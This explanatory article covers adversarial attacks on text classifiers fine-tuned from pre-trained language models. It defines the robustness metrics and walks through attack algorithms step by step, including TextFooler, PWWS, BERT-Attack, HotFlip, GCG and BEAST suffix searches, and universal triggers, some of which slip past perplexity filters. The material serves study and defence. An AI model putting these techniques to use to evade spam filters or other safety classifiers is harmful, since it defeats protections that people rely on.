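# Adversarial robustness of fine-tuned text classifiers compared with pre-trained models

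## What are fine-tuned text classifiers and adversarial examples?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate email, or positive and negative film reviews. The usual way to build one is to take a language model already trained on a large amount of general text and train it further on labelled examples of the task. These classifiers score well on ordinary test data, but they make mistakes when someone deliberately edits the input, sometimes by changing a single word that no human reader would think important. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier still gives the right label after such edits.

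Classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples before today's language models existed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004, when the filters were simple linear models, and attacks on deep neural networks to work on image classifiers around 2013. Fine-tuning raises the question of whether a classifier inherits this vulnerability from the pre-trained model or acquires it during the extra training. Researchers cannot test this directly because a pre-trained model outputs no task labels, so every comparison needs a substitute for that model.

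### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the classification head

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pre-training teaches the model to predict tokens in raw text, which needs no human labelling because the text supplies the answers. In masked-word prediction, the training software hides some tokens and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. They did not mask all of them because the mask symbol never appears in the texts the model handles later. In next-word prediction, the model predicts each word from only the preceding ones. Either way, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which has about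 30,000 tokens in BERT. To do this, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its context, and fine-tuning reuses these vectors.

The standard recipe, as Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, describe it, has three steps. The developer takes a pre-trained model, attaches a classification head with randomly initialised weights, and then trains the whole thing, old weights and new, on the labelled data. In BERT the head works on the vector of a special token that stands at the start of every input. Call that vector C, its length H (768 in the smaller BERT) and the number of classes K. The head is then a K × H matrix W, and the class probabilities are

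softmax(C Wᵀ)

where softmax turns K scores into K positive numbers that sum to one. Training pushes up the probability of the correct class. For a two-class task this head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, against 110 million in the model beneath it. Heads do vary. The one that Raman and colleagues put on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, has an extra layer of 768 × 768 weights, or about 590,000. For next-word models, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, removed the final matrix, which turns vectors into token scores, and put a classification head in its place.

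Fine-tuning takes much less data and computation than pre-training. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained on 3.3 billion words, but the labelled datasets they used for one common benchmark had between 2,500 and 392,000 examples, and three passes over the data were enough. Starting from their pre-trained model, each result could be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Google accelerator chip. Fine-tuning the larger BERT on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times, each with a new random head, and kept the best run. A robustness figure from a single run may therefore be unreliable. They also note that C is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning, which is one reason there is no ready-made "BERT before fine-tuning" classifier to compare with.

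### The models that recur

Six families of pre-trained models appear often in this literature. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA use the context on both sides of a word, while GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 predict each word using only the words before it.

- BERT, from Google, is the masked-word model described above. It comes with 110 million or 340 million parameters (trained weights) and learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books.
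- RoBERTa is BERT with a better training recipe. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained for longer, on over 160GB of text instead of 16GB, and varied the masks. They also dropped BERT's second training task, which was to tell whether two passages belong together. The "robustly" in RoBERTa's full name refers to this tuning and has nothing to do with attacks.
- ELECTRA learns to spot swapped words. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, let a small network replace some tokens with plausible alternatives and trained the main network to mark each token as original or replaced. They then threw the small network away and fine-tuned the main one with a simple linear head.
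- GPT-2 learned next-word prediction from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced it, and the largest of its four versions has 1.5 billion parameters.
- Pythia is a suite for research on model size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public data in the same order.
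- Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, is the newest of the six. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives its pre-training data as 18 trillion tokens, sixty times Pythia's 300 billion, and its seven open sizes run from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

None of these models is close to the state of the art in late 2026, but text classification doesn't require a very capable model. The smallest Pythia classifier that Howe and colleagues tested, with 7.6 million parameters, detected spam with 98% accuracy, compared with 99% for one about 1,500 times larger.

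### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed on purpose so that the classifier errs although the correct label stays the same. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write this as two conditions on an original text X and a changed text X′:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε

Here F is the classifier's prediction, Sim scores how similar the two texts are in meaning and grammar, and ε is the minimum score, which the attacker sets. Checking the first condition takes one run of the classifier. The second condition is a proxy for whether a human reader would still give the text its old label, which no formula computes. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) defines the permitted changes as a neighbourhood within which people would keep the label, but for word substitutions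 it also uses a proxy, a fixed list of similar words for each position.

The second condition is easy to meet with images, because pixel values vary continuously and an attacker can shift thousands of them by amounts too small for the eye to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text has no equivalent, since two different strings are never indistinguishable and there is no word partway between "film" and "films". Changing "film" to "films" in the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." flipped the prediction of a BERT classifier for film reviews, although the correct label clearly stayed the same. But a one-word edit can also turn "a good film" into "a bad film", and then the classifier is right to change its prediction.

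An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps a sentence's meaning but changes its true class.

The discreteness of words also makes the attacker's search harder. A 20-word review with 50 possible replacements for each word has 51²⁰ variants, roughly 10³⁴, and an attacker cannot move between them in small, continuous steps as they can with pixels. Attack algorithms are mostly ways of searching a tiny part of that space well. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) identifies sensitivity to tokenisation as another difference from images. A misspelling that a reader barely notices can split a word into quite different fragments, which are the only input the model receives.

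Studies differ in which changes they permit. Jin and colleagues want the altered text to keep its human label, keep its meaning and read naturally. Howe and colleagues use suffix attacks, which leave the original text intact and append a short string of tokens, often gibberish. A human reader would notice the tampering at once, but the correct label mostly stays the same. The design of two of their tasks guarantees this, and they checked a sample by hand in the others. Which restrictions make sense depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but someone whose text reaches the filter before any human reads it can append anything. Success rates measured under different restrictions are therefore not interchangeable.

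### What the attacker can see

NIST sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the weights, and can compute gradients, which show how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each part of the input. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the output. If the classifier returns probabilities, the attack is score-based. The attacker can see, for example, that deleting one word lowered the confidence from 0.98 to 0.71 without changing the label, and then concentrate on that word. If the classifier returns only labels, the attack is decision-based, and the attacker learns very little from most queries.

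Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge of the target model, such as its architecture but not its weights. This fits fine-tuned classifiers fairly well, because a company can keep its spam filter secret while anyone can download the pre-trained model it was built from. An attacker can also build adversarial examples against a substitute model and try them on the target.

White-box tests measure robustness in the worst case, which is NIST's main reason for running them. Black-box tests are closer to what an outsider can do, but they require repeated queries to the classifier. Jin and colleagues used confidence scores and needed an average of 166 queries for a short film review and 4,403 for a news article, where the typical length was 885 words. Robustness against an attacker who sees only labels is weak evidence of robustness against one who has the weights.

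### Random noise and unfamiliar data

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) distinguishes adversarial robustness from tolerance of noise and of data from a different source. Noise, such as careless typing errors, doesn't depend on the classifier, so a test with random typos measures average behaviour, whereas an attacker looks for the worst input available. Average and worst-case results can differ greatly. Suppose appending a random string of tokens to a text flips its label 1% of the time. This is almost harmless as noise, but an attacker who can try 300 independent strings and keep any that works will succeed with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The simplest attack in the experiments of Howe and colleagues works this way.

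A test is adversarial only if someone chooses the edits by their effect on the classifier. Despite the title, the text experiment in *Evasion Attacks* applies a set of surface edits fixed in advance and runs no automated search, so its results are more relevant to noise tolerance than to robustness against an attacker.

A classifier trained on film reviews may also do badly on restaurant reviews, even though nobody is trying to fool it. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) calls this distribution shift, meaning that the test texts, or the mix of labels, come from a different probability distribution than the training data. The survey notes that researchers usually study distribution shift and adversarial examples separately, and suggests treating adversarial examples as a shifted distribution close to the original. That definition is workable, but it leaves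 out the fact that the attacker picks the shift to suit the classifier. Progress on one problem also need not mean equal progress on the other. When Raman and colleagues replaced the classification head with a fill-in-the-word format, accuracy rose by an average of 8% under attack and by 2% on unfamiliar sentiment data.

### Three measures and how they relate

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack, which some papers call after-attack or robust accuracy, is the share of all test inputs that it still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate counts only the inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, and is the share of those that it mislabels afterward. Howe and colleagues explain that the other inputs are excluded because errors on them might reflect a lack of ability at the task rather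 than a lack of robustness.

The three are tied together. Let the test set have N texts, of which the classifier gets R right, and let the attack flip F of those. Clean accuracy is R/N, the success rate is F/R, and accuracy under attack is (R − F)/N. Hence

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

provided that texts which were wrong before the attack still count as wrong after it. Any two of the numbers give the third, which helps when papers report different pairs. Raman and colleagues, for example, give a fine-tuned RoBERTa 93.6% clean accuracy on a sentiment task and 40.2% under one word-substitution attack. The success rate was therefore about 57%.

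The measures can disagree about which of two models is more robust. Take two invented classifiers and 1,000 test texts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 940 | 700 |
| Flipped by the attack | 564 | 350 |
| Correct after the attack | 376 | 350 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.0% | 70.0% |
| Attack success rate | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 37.6% | 35.0% |

Model B is more robust by attack success rate, but model A is more robust by accuracy under attack. Model A loses a larger share of its correct answers, but it starts with so many more that it still has more left after the attack.

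This happens with real models too. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 to detect gender bias in text, once directly and once after training it on related kinds of bias. The additional training raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6% and the attack success rate from 45.2% to 49.1%, but accuracy under attack also rose slightly, from 40.8% to 41.0%. Turbal and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at accuracy under attack would conclude that the extra training had done no harm.

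The success rate is the better guide to how fine-tuning affects robustness, because a model does not score better on it merely by being good at the task. However, attacks on a program that always answers "positive" have a success rate of zero, and on a balanced two-class test the program keeps 50% accuracy under attack. It beats both A and B on both measures despite being useless, so either measure has to be read alongside clean accuracy.

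A less obvious problem is that two models' success rates are measured on different texts. Model A's 940 correct answers include at least 240 texts that model B got wrong. Those texts are probably harder to classify, and plausibly easier to flip. Suppose that A correctly classifies every text that B does, and that the attack flips all 240 of the extra texts. On the 700 texts that both models classify correctly, the attack then flips 324 (46%) for A and 350 (50%) for B. Its higher success rate against A would come entirely from texts that B had already misclassified. A fine-tuned classifier is usually more accurate than an untuned model doing the same task, so comparisons between them can be distorted in this way unless the researchers attack both on the same texts.

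## How are adversarial examples generated against a fine-tuned classifier?

An attack on a text classifier is a search program. It starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly, produces altered versions, and runs the classifier on them until one gets a wrong label. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests six attacks on classifiers from Hugging Face, a public model library. It describes the usual attack as a loop that uses the model's feedback to find vulnerable words or characters, alters them, and tests the result. This loop doesn't depend on fine-tuning, so the same programs also work on networks trained from scratch. Attacks differ in the feedback they use, the edits they make and how they try to preserve meaning.

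### The search problem

Let x be the original text, y its correct label and F_y(x) the probability that the classifier assigns to y. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define the search space as every altered text that the permitted edits can produce and that satisfies a list of constraints C₁ to Cₘ:

S(x) = { T(x) : Cⱼ(x, T(x)) holds for every j }

Here T stands for an edit, such as swapping a word for a synonym. The program has to find a text x′ in S(x) that the classifier mislabels, and it measures its progress by

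score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

In a two-class task, the label flips as soon as this score passes 0.5. Any flip is enough, so the attack can stop there without searching for the highest possible score.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) splits every attack into four parts: a goal (usually to make the classifier output any wrong label), a set of constraints, a transformation that generates candidate edits, and a search method that decides which candidates to try. Its software library rebuilds 16 published attacks from these parts. Many of the attacks share most of their components, and a new one often adds only one or two.

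Attacks can be hard to compare fairly. Yoo and colleagues point out that new attacks often combine a new search method with new rules about permitted edits, and looser rules make any search look better. In their tests on a fine-tuned BERT, the same search method changed the model's predictions for 34% of Yelp reviews under strict synonym rules, and 92% under looser rules with replacements from the HowNet dictionary.

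### TextFooler step by step

Much of the later work uses TextFooler, an attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, as its baseline. TextFooler needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights.

1. Rank the words. The program deletes each word w in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class Y falls: I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If the deletion alone flips the label, it adds the rise in the probability of the new class. With two classes the rise equals the fall, so the importance of such a word doubles. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
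2. List near-synonyms. For the most important word, the program looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors, and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (a cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way). Ordinary word vectors put words with similar contexts close together, which can include opposites, so Jin and colleagues use vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms.
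3. Filter by part of speech. An adjective may replace only an adjective, a noun only a noun.
4. Filter by sentence similarity. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, compares the sentence before and after the swap. The program discards the candidate if the similarity falls below a threshold ε.
5. Substitute. The program runs the classifier on each remaining candidate. If some of them flip the label, it picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct class most, and goes on to the next word in the ranking.

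The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace. Jin and colleagues describe the filter in step 4 in two ways. In their prose, it compares the altered sentence with the original, but in their pseudocode, it compares the altered sentence with the version just before the latest replacement. The pseudocode's filter could therefore let through several small shifts in meaning that add up to a large one.

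As an example, take the invented review "A warm and funny film with superb acting", which a two-class sentiment classifier labels positive with probability 0.96. All the scores below are invented too. Deleting the words one at a time gives this ranking, after the stop words "a", "and" and "with" have dropped out:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.71 | 0.25 |
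| funny | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| warm | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| acting | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |

TextFooler first tries to replace "superb". Suppose the word's neighbours are "superbly", "gorgeous", "excellent" and "splendid". The part-of-speech filter removes "superbly", and the similarity filter removes "gorgeous". The probability of "positive" is 0.97 with "excellent" and 0.84 with "splendid". Neither word flips the label, so the program keeps "splendid", which gives the lower probability, and moves on to "funny".

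The neighbours of "funny" are "laughable", "amusing", "humorous" and "comical". The similarity filter discards "laughable". The classifier now gives a positive probability of 0.58 for "amusing", 0.46 for "humorous" and 0.38 for "comical", so the last two flip the label to negative. Although "comical" lowers the probability more, TextFooler picks "humorous" because the sentence encoder rates the resulting sentence closer to the original. The final sentence is "A warm and humorous film with splendid acting". The search took 14 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and five for the candidates.

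Real searches go through longer candidate lists. Against a fine-tuned BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per film review in the IMDB dataset, where reviews are about 215 words long. Some substitutions look harmless. In a negative film review, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an older kind of network then labelled the review positive.

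The sentence filter slows the attack but improves the replacements. When Jin and colleagues switched it off, the average number of queries per short review fell from 166 to 131, but the program replaced "expressive" with "diction" in a description of animated faces. With the filter on, it chose "affective", which is closer in meaning but still unnatural in a review.

### What the ranking is worth

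TextFooler searches greedily. It commits to "splendid" before checking whether changing "funny" alone would have been enough, and it never revisits that choice. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that S(x) contains no adversarial example. The success rate of any such attack is a lower bound on the share of texts an attacker could flip under the same rules.

Two experiments give seemingly conflicting evidence on whether ranking words by importance helps an attack. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead of the most important ones, keeping the share of changed words the same, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. But when Yoo and colleagues let the program continue through all the words under strict synonym rules, a random order flipped the prediction for 30% of Yelp reviews, compared with 34% for TextFooler's order. The random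 order needed a third as many queries because it used none for ranking.

These results are consistent with each other if ranking mostly reduces the number of edits. A random order also reaches the important words, but only after changing many unimportant ones. Ranking probably does more than reduce edits, because with replacements from HowNet, the random order flipped the classifier's prediction on 72% of the reviews and the ranked order on 92%.

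More thorough searches find more adversarial examples but use far more queries. Yoo and colleagues compared several search methods on the same fine-tuned BERT with the same permitted edits. In the table, W is the number of words in the text and T is the largest number of replacements for any one word. The last two columns give the average number of queries per text under the strict synonym rules.

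| Search method | Queries grow with | Short film review | Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by gradient | W × T | 14 | 55 |
| Ranking by deletion (TextFooler) | W × T | 29 | 189 |
| Ranking by weighted saliency (PWWS) | W × T | 41 | 259 |
| Greedy, no ranking | W² × T | 35 | 810 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 8 × W² × T | 175 | 5,546 |
| Genetic algorithm | rounds × population × T | 516 | 5,098 |
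| Particle swarm | rounds × population × W × T | 2,413 | 20,279 |

Greedy search without a ranking tries every replacement at every position before each edit. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best altered texts instead of one. The genetic and particle-swarm methods keep a population of 60 altered texts and combine the more successful ones over up to 20 rounds. On Yelp reviews, the particle swarm changed the classifier's prediction for 47% of the texts, compared with 34% for ranking by deletion. An attacker who pays for each query would probably still choose ranking, which most published attacks use.

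### Replacements from WordNet

Probability weighted word saliency, or PWWS, changes both the source of the words and their order. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. For every word, the program first finds the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct class most, and calls this drop ΔP. It then puts an "unknown" symbol in the word's place and records the drop that this causes, which is the word's saliency S. It replaces words in descending order of

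H(w) = softmax(S)_w × ΔP(w)

until the label flips. TextFooler ranks a word by the effect of its absence, whereas PWWS also takes into account how much damage the best available synonym does. To do so it has to try every synonym of every word before it makes its first substitution.

The order in which PWWS replaces words depends mostly on ΔP, and less on saliency than the method's name suggests, because the softmax weights are proportional to e^S. If the saliencies in the invented review equal the deletion scores, the saliency of "superb" is 25 times that of "film", but its weight is only e^0.24, or about 1.27, times as large. Suppose that replacing "funny" with "laughable" lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.40, while the best synonym of "superb" lowers it only to 0.84. PWWS then replaces "funny" first, and that single edit flips the label.

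WordNet lists words that can mean the same thing, but they don't always do so in a given sentence. Changing "a warm and funny film" to "a warm and laughable film", for example, changes the meaning of the review. PWWS has no sentence filter that could stop this swap, and one of the published examples makes it in a positive movie review.

PWWS treats names differently. It replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with another of the same type, choosing the one that occurs most often in texts of the other classes. This may change the facts in a news story without changing its topic.

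*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) also replaces words with WordNet synonyms, but uses LIME to choose which words to replace. LIME estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. One of the paper's sample replacements, "Average" to "average", changes only the capitalisation.

### Replacements from a masked language model

A synonym table lists replacements for a word without regard to the rest of the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a table may offer "broke" for "poor". A model pre-trained on masked-word prediction can instead supply words that fit the context. BAE and BERT-Attack both use BERT for this, so attackers can use the pre-trained model against classifiers fine-tuned from it.

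BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. It then masks the chosen word and takes BERT's 50 most probable words for that position as candidates. These preserve the grammar but not necessarily the meaning. For example, if BAE masks "good" in "the food was good", BERT may just as naturally predict "bad". BAE therefore applies a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8, along with a part-of-speech filter when it replaces words.

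BAE can also insert words, by placing a mask next to an existing word. Garg and Ramakrishnan test four modes: replace, insert, either one, or both at the same position. For the positive sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". BAE in replacement mode produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which a person might write. The insertion mode added "lovely", "platform" and "pleasant", and the classifier switched to negative even though two of those words are praise.

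BERT-Attack leaves the word visible. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, explain why with the sentence "I like the cat." If a mask hides "cat", then "dog" fits just as well, but if BERT processes the full sentence, its predictions for that position stay closer to the original word. Leaving the words visible also saves computation, since one pass through BERT yields candidates for every position. The attack proceeds in these steps:

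- It ranks the words by how much the classifier's output for the correct class falls when a mask symbol replaces each of them, and keeps only a fixed percentage from the top of the list.
- It takes BERT's K most probable words for each position. If BERT splits a word into t fragments, it forms all Kᵗ combinations of predicted fragments and has BERT rank them by how plausible they are. With K = 50 and three fragments that is already 125,000 combinations.
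- It removes stop words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms, because BERT's predictions don't distinguish a word from its opposite.
- It substitutes greedily, like TextFooler, until the label flips.

BERT-Attack needed an average of 454 queries on IMDB reviews, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler. In one positive review, BERT-Attack changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", and the fine-tuned classifier labelled the review negative. The new phrase is odd English, but the review is still clearly positive.

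Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE's replacement mode was sometimes weaker than TextFooler against a BERT classifier, though not against older networks. They suggest this is because the classifier and the model that supplies the replacement words started from the same weights, so BERT's predictions may not disturb the classifier's internal representations enough, but they did not isolate this cause. BERT-Attack also uses BERT to attack a BERT classifier, and it left lower accuracy than TextFooler on all four classification datasets in its evaluation, so any protection from shared weights is easy to overcome.

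### Misspellings and look-alike characters

A reader has little trouble with "fo0lish", so an attacker may not need a synonym. TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, tries five edits on each important word:

- insert a space into the word ("f oolish")
- delete a letter from the middle ("folish")
- swap two neighbouring letters in the middle ("fooilsh")
- replace a letter with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard ("fo0lish")
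- replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors ("silly")

It keeps whichever edit lowers the probability of the correct class most, as long as the text stays above a similarity threshold.

For long documents, the black-box version saves queries by ranking sentences first. It classifies each sentence on its own, ignores those whose label differs from the document's, and starts with the sentence that most strongly supports the document's label. It then ranks the words in that sentence by the effect of deleting each one. A white-box version skips these queries and ranks the words by gradients.

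Misspellings work against older networks because these have a fixed dictionary and give every word outside it the same "unknown" vector, so one wrong letter erases the word's information. This explanation doesn't apply to BERT, which splits an unfamiliar word into fragments and so keeps some of that information. TextBugger's original tests covered logistic regression, two older kinds of network and ten online services, so its success there doesn't show how well it works on a fine-tuned transformer (the type of network that includes BERT and the other models in this literature). Ren and colleagues also object that a spell checker in front of the classifier can undo common misspellings.

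Attacks succeed far more often when the edits are chosen by their effect on the classifier. On the older networks, altering a random tenth of the words fooled the classifier less than 3% of the time, compared with at least 80% for the white-box TextBugger. The fixed edits in *Evasion Attacks*, such as "netw0rk cust0mer", also failed to make a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reclassify any of a small set of spam messages as legitimate.

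### Gradients choose the edit

An attacker with the weights can estimate the effect of thousands of edits at once. HotFlip, from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represents each character as a vector with one entry per letter of the alphabet, all zero except for a 1 at the letter in question. Changing letter a to letter b moves the 1 from one entry to another. If J is the classifier's loss, which is high when the correct class has a low probability, then the change in loss is approximately

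ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give these derivatives for every letter at every position. A 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 possible single-letter changes. HotFlip estimates the effect of each change from this one computation, whereas a black-box attacker would have to test them one by one.

The estimate can be wrong because it is linear and changing a letter is a large jump. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradients after each change and uses beam search to keep several partly altered texts as candidates. With b texts in the beam and r changes, this takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. In a news item about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" alone changed the label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

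The method, which uses gradients to speed up the search, can also replace whole words, but it then needs rules to preserve the sentence's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to match the original's part of speech and have a similar word vector. They didn't allow stop words to be replaced or a word to be swapped for another form of itself. Under these rules, changing one or two words produced only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the sentences that their sentiment classifier got right.

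A2T (short for "Attacking to Training") makes more modest use of gradients. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, wanted an attack cheap enough to run repeatedly during training, and started from TextFooler. They replaced the deletion ranking with

I(wᵢ) = ‖∇ₑᵢ L‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient with respect to the word's vector eᵢ. For a word of several fragments they take the average. This number shows how sensitive the loss is to the word, but not which replacement would raise it. A2T therefore still has to try the candidates one after another, as TextFooler does.

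A2T also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder, which filters candidate sentences, with a version of DistilBERT trained to compare sentences. The encoder takes up to 9GB of graphics memory, and DistilBERT needs about a tenth of that. Attacking a fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews took TextFooler 17,268 seconds. Gradient ranking alone cut this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988. Query counts don't reflect all of this speedup because they exclude the time an attack spends running its own helper models. Yoo and Qi also tried A2T-MLM, a variant that takes its replacements from BERT. They note that synonym vectors preserve meaning better but may make the sentence less fluent, while BERT's replacements are more fluent but may change the meaning.

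### Appending a suffix

Suffix attacks need no synonym table or sentence filter because they keep all the original words. Howe and colleagues use three suffix attacks on classifiers fine-tuned from Pythia and Qwen2.5.

The baseline attack appends ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary to the input, and draws ten new ones until the predicted label changes or it reaches its limit on attempts. It needs only the predicted label, but it doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose the next tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible suffixes of this length.

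GCG, which stands for greedy coordinate gradient, searches the same space with the help of the weights. It works in rounds:

1. Start with ten arbitrary tokens at the end of the text.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these ten tokens. The loss here measures how far the prediction is from the wrong label that the attacker wants.
3. Use the gradient to pick out a set of promising changes, each of which replaces one token.
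4. Run the classifier on these candidates, keep the best one, and go back to step 2.

GCG uses gradients much as HotFlip does, but on tokens instead of letters. With ten positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gradient roughly estimates the effect of half a million single-token changes. GCG then measures the real effect of the most promising changes to correct for errors in the estimate. Howe and colleagues optimise a separate suffix for each text, which makes the attack very strong, and more rounds make it stronger.

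BEAST builds its suffix from left to right and needs the classifier's probabilities but no gradients. In each round it extends each of seven partial suffixes with seven different next tokens, runs the classifier on the resulting 49 candidates, and keeps the seven with the lowest loss. After 25 rounds the suffix has 25 tokens and BEAST has tested around 1,200 candidates.

BEAST samples the next tokens of its suffix from a language model, which makes the suffix look more like ordinary text. The original version samples from the model under attack, but a fine-tuned classifier no longer predicts tokens, so Howe and colleagues use a small pre-trained model instead. They also built a filter to reject improbable text, which is an obvious defence against random strings. The BEAST suffixes got past it, at least on a random sample.

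### One string for many inputs

All the attacks above search again for every new text. A universal trigger is a short string that an attacker finds once and then adds to any input. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, define it as the string t that minimises the average loss over a dataset D:

t* = argmin E_{x∈D} [ L(f(x; t), ŷ) ]

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, f is the classifier, and (x; t) is the text with the trigger at its beginning or end. The search requires the weights and a collection of texts. Like GCG, it uses gradients to replace trigger tokens step by step, but it averages over many texts instead of working on one. After the search, using the trigger takes no queries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) notes that triggers found this way can transfer to other models, so an attacker could search on a copy and use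 the result on a system whose weights are secret.

Wallace and colleagues found triggers by this method in 2019, among them "zoning tapping fiennes", which turns positive film reviews negative. A nonsense string like this is easy to detect. Arockiaraj and colleagues therefore look for triggers that read like normal phrases. Their program generates 100 candidate words for each of three positions, keeps only common sequences such as adverb, adjective and noun, and carries the best five partial triggers forward with beam search. It ranks these triggers by

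classifier loss on the correct label − 0.00005 × perplexity

plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Perplexity measures how improbable the string is according to GPT-2. It ranged up to about 100,000, so the small factor puts it on the same scale as the classifier loss, which lay between 0 and 5.

The best triggers reduced accuracy on positive sentences from 91% to 4%, and on negative sentences from 89% to 12%. However, one of the triggers that turned positive sentences negative was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that opens with these words and then praises the film is no longer clearly positive, and a human reader might hesitate over it too. Even "bad bad bad", which the researchers wrote by hand, reduced accuracy to 38%. Much of the effect probably comes from the classifier responding to sentiment words, as it should. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is better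 evidence of a real weakness because it expresses no opinion.

The same doubt applies to any suffix attack on a sentiment task, since an optimiser can choose words that carry an opinion. It applies much less to spam, because adding a polite sentence to the end of an advertisement doesn't make it legitimate mail.

### The attacks side by side

In the table, W again stands for the number of words in the text. "Probabilities" means the attacker can submit texts and see the class probabilities. "Weights" means the attacker has full access to the model.

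| Attack | Access needed | Type of edit | Cost per text | How it protects the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Probabilities | Near-synonyms | W queries, then up to 50 per word | Synonym vectors, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| PWWS | Probabilities | WordNet synonyms, names | W queries, plus one for every synonym of every word | WordNet, same type of name |
| BERT-Attack | Probabilities | Words that fit the context | W queries, then up to K per word | Original word visible to BERT, antonym filter for sentiment |
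| BAE | Probabilities | Replaced or inserted words | W queries, then up to 50 per mask | Sentence similarity, part of speech for replacements |
| TextBugger | Probabilities or weights | Misspellings, near words | One query per sentence and word, then a few per changed word | Small edits, sentence similarity |
| HotFlip | Weights | Letters or words | About b forward and b backward passes per change | Few letters; strict similarity rules for words |
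| A2T | Weights for the ranking | Near-synonyms | One gradient computation, then queries for each candidate | Synonym vectors, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| Random suffix | Labels | 10 appended tokens | One query per suffix | Original text intact |
| GCG | Weights | 10 appended tokens | One gradient computation and a batch of queries per round | Original text intact |
| BEAST | Probabilities | 25 appended tokens | About 1,200 queries | Original text intact, likely tokens |
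| Universal trigger | Weights during the search | A few added words | None after the search | Original text intact, but the trigger may carry meaning |

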